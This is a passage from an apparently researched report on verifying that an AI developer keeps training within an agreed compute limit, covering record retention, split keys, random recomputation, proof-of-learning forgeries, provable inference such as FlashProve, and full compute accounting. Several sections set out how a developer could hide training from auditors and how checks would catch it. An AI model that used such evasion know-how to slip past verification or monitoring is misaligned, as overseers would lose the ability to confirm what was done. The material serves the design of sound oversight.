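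Both state laws forbid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but a false statement is hard to prove once the underlying records are gone.

The European Union asks developers to keep more records, and for longer. Its AI Act requires technical documentation for general-purpose models, including the amount of computing used in training. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) commits signatories to keeping old versions of this documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. It also commits them to protecting the documentation from "unintended alterations", but this wording does not cover deliberate ones.

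For the most capable models, the code's safety chapter, published on the website EU Artificial Intelligence Act, also requires signatories to keep descriptions of the model's architecture, its evaluations and their results, and its safety measures for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. They must keep records of serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the incident or of its documentation, whichever is later. They must also keep track of key safety decisions, but the chapter sets no period for this and lets them wait to compile the material until the EU's AI Office asks for it. A compilation made in 2029 would be weak evidence of what managers knew in 2027.

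The ten-year periods start when a model is released, so they may never start for a model that the developer uses only internally. The documentation also gives the total computing used, but not the job records a regulator would need to check that total. An agreement like the one in the running case would need its own list of records and its own retention period. The simplest rule would be to keep everything until several years after the agreement ends, since under a fixed period of five years from creation, the earliest records could be deleted while the agreement was still in force.

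### The rule for American brokers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 17a-4, set out in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, is a stricter model. Brokers must keep some core records for six years and business communications for three, with both easily accessible for the first two years, and must keep board minutes for the life of the firm. Their electronic systems must automatically verify that the storage process is complete and accurate, and must have a backup or equivalent protection. When an SEC examiner asks for a record, the broker must immediately provide it and any information needed to find it.

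Brokers used to have to store electronic records in a form that nobody could overwrite. The SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) describes a second option they have had since that year. They may use an ordinary system if it records every change and deletion, with the time and, where applicable, the person responsible, and can recreate the original record. This option would suit an AI developer because it works with the company's existing systems. However, the broker runs its own audit trail, and an AI developer would too, so the developer would still need to send hashes of its records to outsiders.

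Staff can also get around retention rules without deleting anything, by having important conversations elsewhere. Employees at many brokers and other financial firms discussed business in text messages on personal phones, which their employers did not archive. The resulting SEC cases led to more than $2.2 billion in penalties, according to SIFMA, a trade group for brokers, as cited in FindKnowDo's *SIFMA Calls on SEC to Amend Communications and Record Retention Rules*. The head of the Investment Company Institute, a fund industry group, called the penalties asset managers paid "vastly disproportionate" in the group's *SEC Should Adapt Off-Channel Communications Rules for 21st Century* (2026).

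Brokers must keep communications about their "business as such", and firms disagree about what that covers. According to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026), the SEC put a proposal to clarify or remove the phrase on its agenda for October 2026. An AI agreement could avoid some of this disagreement by requiring specific records instead of broad categories of conversation. For example, it could require a signed approval that gives reasons before any run passes 10^26 FLOP. Passing that threshold without one would be a breach, whatever the managers had texted each other.

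### Two nuclear declarations

Nuclear inspectors have faced the same problem as the regulator in 2029, except that they had to check a country's whole production history rather than a company's training runs. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, dismantled them by 1991, and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty that year. It then declared its nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had to determine whether the declaration was complete. Counting the declared uranium could not establish this, because the count would miss any uranium South Africa had not declared.

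The inspectors used the operating records of the pilot plant that had made the highly enriched uranium, which had closed in 1990, to estimate how much it could have produced over its lifetime. They then compared the estimate with the declaration. The first calculations left an apparent discrepancy. After further work, with extensive help from South African officials, the agency concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made. South Africa had destroyed many of the technical documents on the weapons, and did not admit until 1993 that it had built them, but the production records survived. The equivalent records for an AI developer are those of its chips and the jobs run on them. A regulator could use these to estimate how much training was possible and how much of it the declared runs account for.

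North Korea's declaration failed a similar check. In 1992 it told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium once, in 1990, and obtained about 90 grams. Inspectors took samples from the plant and measured how far one form of plutonium had decayed into americium, which shows when the plutonium was last purified. The results pointed to several separations over a number of years. In 1993 North Korea refused access to two sites where the agency expected to find waste from those separations. The samples showed that the declaration was wrong but not how much plutonium was missing. In 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor's fuel in a way that kept inspectors from reconstructing the reactor's history, destroying much of the evidence that could have shown the missing amount.

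A regulator cannot tell when a checkpoint was made by examining it, as it could with plutonium, and this favours a dishonest developer. The regulator therefore depends on hashes that outsiders received at the time and on evidence that other companies keep, such as power bills.

### Reasons not to keep records

A developer's lawyers have good reason to worry that any records the company keeps will end up in court. In May 2025, a US court hearing The New York Times's copyright suit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. The order stopped applying to new conversations that September, but the court later required OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Training data could be just as useful to copyright owners. If a model hurts someone, a memo in which a safety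 engineer objected to the training run could be the main exhibit.

But deletion has legal risks too. If a party to a US federal case destroys electronic records it had a duty to preserve, in order to keep them from its opponent, the court can presume that the records were unfavourable to that party. An honest developer may also need the memo to show that managers took the objection seriously. Lawmakers can reduce these risks somewhat. California and New York exempt incident reports from their public records laws, though the exemptions don't by themselves stop a litigant from demanding the developer's own copy. An agreement could go further and bar courts from using material that a developer kept only for verification. Victims of an accident would object, with some justification, so such a rule should not cover records the developer would have kept anyway.

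Law or contract prevents developers from keeping some records. European privacy law forbids companies to keep personal data longer than its purpose requires, and many business customers have contracts that bar the developer from storing their prompts or answers. These restrictions are less of a problem for the running case, because a limit on training can be checked from job records without reading anyone's conversations. The developer would still need to show that a batch of chips was serving customers, but counts and running times might be enough to start with.

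Training data is harder to keep, because it can contain personal information that someone later has a right to have erased. If the developer removes such an item, a repeated training run may no longer match the original. The developer should log each removal with its date, its legal basis and a hash of the removed data, so that a regulator can distinguish a lawful deletion from one that merely suits the developer. The developer also needs a written schedule for routine deletion, agreed in advance, because otherwise it could call any loss routine.

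Theft is the main danger in keeping weights. An archive of 696 checkpoints gives a thief many models to steal, and those from late in training may be almost as valuable as the final one. The code of practice under the EU Artificial Intelligence Act describes non-state attackers as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A rival state could spend far more. The archive can be slower and more isolated than the systems that serve customers, because nobody needs to read it from day to day. The developer can encrypt it and keep it offline, which leaves the question of who should hold the key.

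### The developer, an escrow agent or a split key

Letting the developer hold all the records is the cheapest arrangement and exposes the fewest secrets, but the developer could then lose, withhold or destroy the evidence. If the company failed, its records might disappear with it. For high-risk AI systems, the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Article 18* requires member states to arrange for documentation to remain available after a bankruptcy. Those rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system.

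Escrow means giving a copy to an independent party that releases it only under agreed conditions. Software buyers already use it to get a supplier's source code if the supplier goes out of business. Article 54 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act has a limited version for AI. A developer based outside the EU appoints a representative inside it, who keeps a copy of the technical documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market. A representative who has reason to think the developer is breaking the rules must resign and tell the AI Office why.

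Brokers' regulators disagree with the industry about how useful outside access to records is. When the SEC proposed dropping a requirement that an independent third party be able to provide a broker's electronic records, FINRA, the industry's self-regulator, objected that it could use that party to get records a firm refused to provide (Federal Register, 2022). The SEC kept the third party as an option but let firms name a senior executive instead. InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs* reports that SIFMA, a trade group, has since asked the SEC to stop requiring cloud companies to promise it access, arguing that the SEC has "rarely – if ever" used such a promise. Rare use is weak evidence against keeping the power, because it may still discourage firms from refusing.

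An escrow agent that holds weights is a second target for thieves, and it could receive a corrupted or irrelevant file without noticing. It should check each deposit against the published hash and occasionally load a checkpoint to confirm that it works. This is easy for the small records but expensive for petabytes of weights, and many developers would refuse to let the weights leave their control.

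Splitting the key lets the developer keep the encrypted archive, so the weights don't have to move, while ensuring that no single party can open it. In a two-of-three scheme, the key is a number, say 42, and a program picks a random slope, say 10, to draw the line y = 42 + 10x. The developer gets the line's value at x = 1, which is 52, the auditor gets 62 at x = 2, and the regulator gets 72 at x = 3. Any two of these points determine the line, and extending it back to x = 0 gives 42. One point isn't enough, because infinitely many lines pass through it. Real systems use enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed value, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

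If any two of the three key shares are enough to open the archive, the auditor and regulator could do so without the developer, which would help if the company refused or no longer existed. Developers may see that as a way for a government to seize their weights. If the developer's share were always necessary, the developer could block access, and the agreement would have to treat a refusal as a breach. The device that creates the key also has to erase its own copy, or a thief could steal the key from the device. Splitting the key doesn't stop whoever holds the disks from wiping them, so someone else needs to store a second encrypted copy of the archive.

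For the running case, a mixture of these arrangements makes sense. Every month, the developer could deposit its job logs, evaluation results, approvals and chip invoices with an escrow agent, since these files are small and losing them would make it hardest to show that the records are complete. The checkpoints could stay encrypted at two sites under different management, with the key split. A rival state would probably trust neither an escrow agent nor an auditor in the developer's own country. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose using a data centre that both sides have verified. Agreed checks could run there on old checkpoints, but only if the developer had kept them.

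## Repeating or proving a declared computation

Recomputation means repeating part of a declared computation to see whether the result matches. If a developer declares that an hour of training turned one checkpoint into the next, the regulator can run the same code on the same data from the first checkpoint and see whether it produces the second. A cryptographic proof lets the regulator check the result without repeating the computation. Along with the result, the developer produces a file that the regulator can check quickly, without needing the weights or the data, and that nobody could feasibly have produced for a false result.

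Either method can show that a logged computation took place, which a log alone cannot. Tests of the finished model measure what it can do, but a regulator can't infer the size of a training run from the scores, because runs of different sizes can produce the same ability. A developer with better data might need 9 × 10^25 FLOP to reach a score that a competitor needs 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP to reach. Conversely, a regulator could repeat every step of a training run and still not know whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

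### Repeating a random sample

The developer prepares for recomputation during the run by hashing each checkpoint, together with the code, the settings, the order of the data and the seed (the number from which the software derives its random choices), and sending outsiders a commitment to these hashes. The regulator then picks random segments to check, a segment being the training between two neighbouring checkpoints. The regulator must pick them after the developer commits, because a developer that knew the choice in advance could compute those segments honestly and invent the rest. For each segment, the developer hands over the starting checkpoint, data and code. The regulator confirms that they match the hashes, repeats the training, compares the result with the developer's next checkpoint, and counts the operations.

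Suppose a share f of the segments is false and the regulator makes n checks. Each check lands on an honest segment with probability 1 − f, so all n checks miss with probability (1 − f)^n. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^n

If 1% of segments are false, 300 checks find at least one 95% of the time, because 0.99^300 is about 0.05. If only one segment in 10,000 is false, the same 300 checks find one 3% of the time. This calculation assumes that a false segment never matches when the regulator repeats it, and that the run has many more segments than the regulator checks.

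The formula does not include the length of the run, so the regulator can save money by making the segments shorter. With hourly checkpoints on the full cluster, a run of 10^26 FLOP has only about 700 segments. Repeating 300 of them covers 43% of the run and costs roughly $60 million at $2 per chip-hour. With one-minute segments, the run has about 42,000 segments, and repeating 300 of them costs about $1 million.

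| Share of segments that are false | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Share of the run repeated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 0.07% | $97,000 |
| 1% | 300 | 0.7% | $1 million |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 7% | $10 million |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 72% | $100 million |

Sampling therefore takes little computing to find widespread falsification but a great deal to find rare falsification. Missing a rare falsification matters little for a promise about total computing. If the developer falsified four minutes out of 42,000 and each held roughly the computing declared for it, the total would hardly change. But a few minutes of training on forbidden material might change how a model behaves, so sampling gives much weaker support to a promise about training data.

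Short segments also need more storage. Keeping a full checkpoint for every minute would take 583 petabytes and cost about $7 million a year. Making the random choice during the run would be cheaper, but this has to be arranged before the run starts. Every hour, the developer would commit to that hour's checkpoints, wait for a random number outside its control, use it to pick one minute, and keep only the checkpoints on either side of that minute. The number could come from the regulator or from a public source such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has published a new one every minute for years. The developer would end up with about 700 one-minute segments in less than 20 petabytes, and in 2029 the regulator could repeat 300 of them in three weeks on 1,000 chips.

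Current designs follow the same pattern. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, proposes drawing random samples from records the developer has already committed to. It proposes rerunning each sample on several kinds of trusted machine, so that one compromised machine could not decide the result. The regulator's machines must hold the developer's weights and code during this work, and Scher and Thiergart call a data centre that rival states would both trust with such secrets "a tall order".

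### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

The idea of using a training transcript as evidence came from disputes over stolen models. A thief may have a model's final weights but no record of the training that produced them. In *Proof-of-Learning: Definitions and Practice* (2021), Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed that the owner save checkpoints and the order of the data, so that a judge could repeat some of the training steps. To save effort, the judge would pick the steps in which the weights changed most, because a forged transcript would probably contain sudden jumps. Jia and colleagues argued from experiments that forging a transcript would take at least as much work as training the model. But repeated training never matched the original exactly, so the judge had to accept any result within a set distance of the recorded one.

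A year later, Rui Zhang and colleagues showed in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* that an attacker could construct a passing transcript with less computation than training requires. In 2023, Congyu Fang and colleagues, including several of the original inventors, published *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*. They found that earlier forgeries failed when the judge changed a few settings, then devised forgeries that needed less computation and worked across many settings. They concluded that nobody could prove such a scheme secure without a better theory of how neural networks learn.

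A developer in the running case would have a different motive from the thief's. It did the training, but wants a transcript that shows less of it. The forgeries are still relevant, because a forgery that takes little compute gives a short, false training history that ends at the real weights. But a forger who works backwards from a finished model needs to know its weights, and a developer that must commit to a checkpoint every hour doesn't know them yet. Regular commitments therefore block some forgeries that would have worked if the developer had only handed over a transcript at the end.

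Yonadav Shavit applied the idea to treaties in 2023, in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla was a DeepMind language model). Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights in their memory, inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training transcript that explained each record. Shavit left open how to make the transcript hard to forge.

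Dami Choi, Shavit and David Duvenaud took up that problem later the same year in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They required the starting weights to come from a random number generator that the verifier could rerun, so that nobody could pass off a partly trained model as a fresh one. They also tested whether each checkpoint did slightly better on the data the developer said it had just used, as models do for a while after training on a text. If it didn't, the transcript was suspect. These tests caught all the forgeries then known from the proof-of-learning literature, but new ones might evade them.

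### Chips that give slightly different results

The tolerance that forgers exploited exists because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps four significant digits and has to add 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000, and adding the second 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1,000.8 and rounds to 1,001. AI chips add millions of numbers in parallel, and the order can depend on the type of chip, the software version and how many chips share the work. In training, each step starts from the weights that the last one produced, so the differences grow.

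If a regulator tolerates large differences between the original computation and the repeat, forgery becomes easier, but a strict tolerance will lead it to accuse honest developers. If an honest segment fails one time in 1,000, an honest developer still has a 26% chance of failing at least one of 300 checks. Short segments reduce the problem because every check restarts from a committed checkpoint, so the differences have only a minute of training to grow.

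Megha Srivastava and colleagues tried to remove the tolerance in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). The trainer computes at higher precision than the model needs, rounds the intermediate results, and records which way it rounded when a value was close to a rounding boundary. An auditor with a different chip follows the recorded rounding decisions and gets exactly the same weights. They did this across three types of Nvidia chip, with an image model and a small language model. The larger model had just over 100 million weights, about one ten-thousandth as many as a trillion-weight model.

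"Optimistic" in their title means that people accept a result unless an auditor challenges it. The auditor then repeats the training and, like the trainer, stores hashes of the weights in a Merkle tree. If their final hashes differ, they compare hashes at the halfway point. If those match, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. They keep halving the range this way, and about 20 comparisons are enough to find the first disputed step among a million. *Verde* (2025) then narrows the dispute from one training step to a single operation, such as one multiplication of two tables of numbers, and a referee recomputes only that operation. *Verde* also uses software that fixes the order of additions, so that different chips give identical results.

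A regulator would not want to repeat a whole $139 million run to start such a dispute. It could repeat sampled segments instead. If one failed to match, the same search would find where the two computations first differed, which could help distinguish a faulty chip from an undeclared change to the data.

Running a finished model is easier to repeat than training one because the weights don't change, so a small difference in one answer doesn't affect the next customer's. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues measured how far a provider's answers diverged from those of a trusted copy of the model run with the same random seed, rather than requiring exact matches. Their method, Token-DiFR, could distinguish a model compressed to four-bit numbers from the original almost perfectly within 300 tokens. *AViD Workshop 2026* adds that answers can vary because many large models send each token to only a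 few of their internal "experts", and a tiny numerical difference can change which ones. At the workshop, Roy Rinberg, one of the Token-DiFR researchers, presented a prototype that overcomes such problems for inference.

Repeating a very large training run exactly is further off. A regulator with 1,000 chips would have to add numbers in the same order as a cluster of 100,000. The developer would therefore have to record how it divided the work, including every change it made when chips broke down. Fixing the order of additions can also slow training, and a developer can't introduce it afterwards.

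### How a proof can be quicker than the computation

A method that Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s can check a matrix multiplication without repeating it. Matrix multiplication is an operation on tables of numbers, and it makes up most of the computing in an AI model. Suppose someone says that A × B = C, where each matrix has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Repeating the calculation in the ordinary way takes 10^12 multiplications. The checker instead picks a column of random numbers, r, and computes A × (B × r) and C × r, which takes about 3 × 10^8 multiplications, over 3,000 times fewer. The two results are equal if C is correct. If C contains any error, they almost certainly differ, because the person who made C could not have known r.

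Modern proof systems extend this idea to whole computations and hide the numbers involved. In one large family, the developer writes out all the intermediate values and encodes them so that an error in one value affects most of the encoding. It then commits to the encoding with a Merkle tree. A hash of the tree's root determines which few positions the developer must reveal. The developer can't choose convenient positions because changing anything in the encoding changes the root and therefore the selection. Random values mixed into the encoding prevent the revealed positions from exposing the hidden numbers. A proof that reveals nothing except that the statement is true is called a zero-knowledge proof. If it is also short and doesn't require the parties to exchange messages back and forth, it is called a zkSNARK.

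The drawback for the developer is that proving an AI inference has historically taken many orders of magnitude more computing than the inference itself, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*. At the May workshop, Bing-Jyue Chen of the University of Illinois described how researchers had narrowed this gap over two years, making real-time proofs for the largest models plausible in the coming years.

### FlashProve

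On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team released an open-source prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a model provider can commit to a model and then prove that each answer came from it. A customer could then detect whether the provider had substituted a cheaper model or an attacker had tampered with the answers. Anthropic also wants such proofs to help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

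FlashProve works in two stages. The provider first computes a commitment to one exact set of weights, which takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). Then, for each request, a chip produces a proof that the committed weights generated the answer. The proof is a zkSNARK and reveals nothing about the weights. It is built from hash functions, and Anthropic expects this design to withstand future quantum computers.

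The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a Meta model with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. A single Nvidia H100 chip proved about 110 tokens per second with 24 requests in a batch, and 17 with one request at a time. The system is fast partly because the work of proving grows with the number of active weights. It also proves requests in batches after the model has answered them, when it can process all the tokens of an answer together instead of one after another. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that only one earlier system had proved this model's answers, and that it needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At its batch speed, FlashProve needs about nine seconds for the same number.

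Each request of 1,024 tokens produces a proof of about 19 megabytes, though the text is only a few kilobytes. An ordinary processor takes 17 seconds to check the proof. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports that the overhead is typically about 72 times the chip time of ordinary inference, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. At the typical overhead, a company that served customers with 1,000 chips would need about 72,000 more to prove every answer.

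A regulator would need far fewer proofs if it made the provider commit to all its answers, then demanded proofs for 300 chosen at random. One chip could produce these in about 47 minutes. If the provider had used a different model for 1% of its answers, the proofs would expose this 95% of the time. Proving one answer in every thousand would add only about 7% to the provider's chip time. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to sample within each computation as well. The provider commits to a record of the intermediate values, and the customer checks a few randomly chosen paths through it. This cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds on two small models, though checking only a few paths gives the customer less assurance than a full proof.

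FlashProve's most obvious limitation is that a request can't exceed 1,024 tokens, perhaps two pages of text, whereas AI agents routinely work with hundreds of thousands of tokens. The software is also new. Anthropic's model Claude helped write it, so the team stated the main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, and that it has not formally verified the program that produces the proofs. A mistake in that program should not let a false proof past a sound checker, but it could leak information about the weights, which would worry developers more than regulators. Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress".

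A FlashProve proof connects an answer to a set of weights. It provides no evidence of how the developer trained those weights, how much computing the training used, or what else the chip did. Proving training is harder, and researchers have only begun to work on it. *AViD Workshop 2026* mentions two groups, at the University of Birmingham and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, that discussed proofs of how much computing a training run used.

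In the running case, repeating 300 one-minute segments takes 0.7% of the run's computing, or about $1 million. If proving training took 72 times as much computing as doing it, which is only a guess based on the figure for inference, proving the same segments would take 52%, or about $72 million. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* accordingly makes recomputation on isolated machines its tentative first choice and zero-knowledge proofs its second, to use if they mature.

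### Verifying inference only, or training too

Inference is easier to verify than training, so some researchers want an agreement to start with it. Under inference-only verification, a developer shows that its monitored chips only run permitted models. This suits a pause, because if every chip is doing inference, nobody is training. Training verification checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as the 10^26 FLOP limit in the running case. In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) says this is arguably more technically demanding but would let some training continue. Lui notes that AI 2040, a published plan for slowing AI development, puts inference first and verified training second.

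One argument for building inference checks first is timing. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, points out that verification tools aren't ready to deploy, so a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification would let the data centres restart. A treaty that let companies keep serving customers would cost much less than one that shut their data centres, and would be more likely to be signed. Companies may build inference checks even without a treaty, because customers want to know which model they are paying for and developers want to detect tampering by their own staff.

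*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* makes the optimistic guess that strict checks of this kind would probably be enough to make training with current methods infeasible, and that finding a way round them would take at least a year unless AI greatly sped up the research. If a verifier recomputes a model's outputs and compares them strictly enough, the outputs have almost no room for other data, so a developer would struggle to pass the products of hidden work from one group of chips to another. These are estimates rather than test results, and AI is already speeding up research at the leading companies.

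Lui doesn't oppose work on inference checks, but does oppose relying mostly on them, both technically and politically. There is good reason for that caution, because few of the parties now calling for limits want to stop all training. Amodei has proposed speed limits while rejecting a pause, and the laws in California and New York apply to models above a certain amount of training compute. Tools that verify only inference would let governments check a pause but not the milder rules they are more likely to adopt. An inference-only rule would also forbid harmless training, including small runs to correct a model's faults.

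The line between inference and training is not always clear. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores them, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what worked. Making the attempts is inference, and it can use more computing than the training that follows. Chips that passed an inference check could therefore still be producing data for a later training run.

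Governments that needed an emergency pause within a year could reasonably start with inference checks. These are not enough for the running case, because the developer promised to keep its training below a limit rather than stop training entirely. They would still save the regulator work by showing that some chips were only serving customers. Inference and training checks also share some preparation, since both need commitments to weights and code, reproducible arithmetic and a secure place to repeat the work.

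### A run larger than its declared size

Suppose that the run of 1 March to 9 May 2027 used 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and that the manager entered 9 × 10^25 FLOP in the log on the day it ended. If the manager falsified only that number, the regulator could detect it from the transcript without repeating any of the computation. A trillion-weight model that uses all its weights takes about 6 × 10^12 FLOP per token, so a run of the declared size would have processed 15 trillion tokens, but the transcript would show 20 trillion.

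The developer would therefore need a transcript that reached the same final weights with a quarter of the training missing. If it committed to a checkpoint every 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, the real run would have about 833 segments, but the transcript could contain only 625. If the developer spread the extra computing evenly by using more data in every step than it declared, every segment would be false, and the first one the regulator repeated would not match. If a third of the segments were false, a dozen random checks would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one.

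A developer might instead put all the missing training into a single gap, so that two neighbouring checkpoints in the transcript were really 209 segments apart. Random sampling is poor at finding this because the formula depends on the share of segments that are false, not on how much computing they hide, and here only one segment in 625 is false. Even if the regulator repeated 300 different segments, nearly half the run, it would have only a 48% chance of including the false one. With one-minute segments, 300 checks would find it less than 1% of the time.

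Jia's method of looking for the largest changes works better. The regulator can measure how far the weights moved between each pair of checkpoints, which takes very little computing, and repeat the segments with unusually large changes. Repeating one segment would take 1,000 chips about four days and cost $200,000. Since developers usually make smaller adjustments to the weights towards the end of training, the regulator should compare each change with those around it rather than with the average for the whole run. The method requires the weights from every checkpoint, so the gap would be much harder to find if the developer had kept only a random sample.

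The missing training could also have happened before or after the declared run. If it happened before, the developer's supposedly fresh starting weights would already reflect it, and the regulator can check this by regenerating the weights from the declared seed and comparing the two sets. If it happened after, the model in use would differ from the last declared checkpoint. For a model that serves customers, the regulator could compare a sample of its answers with the checkpoint's, or demand proofs like FlashProve's. If only the developer's staff used the model, outsiders would have no answers to check.

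Developers could understate their computing most in reinforcement learning. A developer might declare the computing that updated the weights but omit what the model used to make its attempts. A repeated segment would still match perfectly, because it starts from the recorded attempts and doesn't measure the computing used to produce them. In the running case, all the computing that went into a model's weights counts, so the developer would also have to log the jobs that produced the attempts, and the regulator would repeat a sample of those jobs as inference. Attempts that the developer discarded would not appear in the training data. Like an undeclared run, they would show up only in an account of what all the developer's chips were doing.

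## Accounting for all of a developer's computing

Compute accounting means explaining how a developer used all of its chip time, to show that none went to a hidden run. The total is the number of chips multiplied by the length of the period, and the regulator subtracts every declared use from it. In the running example, 100,000 chips provide about 1.75 billion chip-hours over 2027 and 2028. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, or 4% of the total. If the developer can account for all but 10 million chip-hours, the remainder is too small for an entire forbidden run.

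Only a complete account of a developer's computing can support a promise never to do something. The EU asks for the computing used to train one model, which would not be enough. Computing suits this kind of proof because a chip can do only a limited amount of work in an hour. According to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), outsiders can verify the amount of computing and how it is allocated, either now or in the near future.

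### False uses and missing chips

A developer's account of its computing can miss a forbidden training run because it misstates what some chips were doing or because it omits chips. In the first case, the developer might declare all 100,000 of its chips but say that 4,000 were serving customers when they were training a model. In the second, it might have 104,000 chips and declare only 100,000. Every entry in the account may then be true, even though the forbidden run took place on the 4,000 undeclared chips.

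The regulator can check the allocation by asking for the code and data behind a declared job and repeating part of that job. It needs sellers' invoices, cloud contracts and visits to data centres to check the inventory. Usage reports signed by the chips could help with both.

In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2040, argues that nearly every limit on AI development short of switching the chips off depends on both checks. One example is a rule that makes a developer wait before using a new model in its own research. The rule doesn't mention computing, but an auditor would have to confirm that no internal job was running the model, that the developer wasn't getting the same help through its public product, and that the account covered all of the developer's chips. A rule that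 every AI agent must have a monitor also depends on a full account, because the developer could run unmonitored agents on chips it hadn't disclosed.

Developers and their critics disagree about which limit to adopt. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, has advocated blocking the internal use of new models instead of moving computing away from research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a cap on research computing to be about as good as blocking internal use, or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. If Lifland is right, a developer can start accounting for all of its computing before this disagreement is settled.

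### The AI Futures Project's proposal

The most detailed design so far is in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026). It proposes "verified compute allocation disclosures", in which a company logs all its computing, sorts it by purpose, publishes the totals, and has an outside auditor check them. Dean and Larsen want governments or companies to use these disclosures to cap the share of computing that goes into making AI more capable. In the blog version, they roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They published quickly because they think the matter is urgent, and say they are not very confident in any given detail.

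The company would start with a database of workloads. Each entry would give the type of chip, the time window and the number of chip-hours, along with facts that depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Who started it | What else the entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets, the AI agent that launched the job, and any jobs or agents it launched in turn |
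| Serving customers | The customer's access key | Model, number of tokens, and whether the work feeds into training |
| Internal inference | The internal access key | The same, plus any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | The monitor's owner | Model, number of tokens, and the work it was monitoring |

For the last three kinds, the company also keeps the transcript unless a contract forbids it. The links between jobs are useful because AI agents now start much of the work. If an agent launched 200 experiments overnight, an auditor without the links would see 200 small, seemingly unrelated jobs. The entry for research has no field for the model in training, so the developer in the running case would need to add the hash of each job's starting weights to let the regulator add up all the computing that went into one model.

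Next, the company converts all its computing to a single unit, such as an hour on Nvidia's H100 chip. If a newer chip does 2.5 times as much work per hour, 96,000 hours on it count as 240,000 H100-hours. But the newer chip might be 2.5 times as fast at training and four times as fast at inference, which depends more on memory speed. A developer that chose its own ratios could make its research look smaller by giving a low ratio to the chips that did most of it. Dean and Larsen propose that companies publish their ratios. An agreement could go further and fix the ratios before the developer knew which ones would suit it.

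The company then uses AI classifiers and human judgement to separate capability research from everything else. Dean and Larsen define capability research broadly, as any work that improves what models can do, even if it also makes them safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training more capable models, and any internal inference that supports these activities.

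They admit that a crisp definition is hard to give, but argue that the exact line matters little if nobody can use the exempt computing to advance capabilities much. Research on getting models to follow instructions more faithfully, for example, makes them both safer and more useful, so it would fall under the cap. Counting such research closes an obvious loophole, but it also gives a developer close to its cap a reason to cut it. IFP, a think tank, would instead specify which automated research activities pose severe risks and move resources away from any that pass a threshold. Auditors would probably find a list easier to apply, but it would miss any dangerous activity nobody had thought to include.

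Unused computing gets its own category, which includes spare machines kept ready to replace broken ones, downtime, and new racks not yet in service.

In Dean and Larsen's example, a company spends 64% of its computing on capability research, 19% on serving customers, 4% on classifiers that detect misuse and 4% on other research, while 7% is idle. The remaining 2% serves customers but also contributes to training, so Dean and Larsen count it with capability research, for a total of 66%. In a second example, the company has cut that total to 20% and raised the share spent on serving customers to 51%.

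The company would publish these shares perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, its conversion ratios, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects outside capability research, chosen at random with probability proportional to the computing each used. The disclosure would at first be part of the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and later move to financial filings or another channel where false statements carry real liability.

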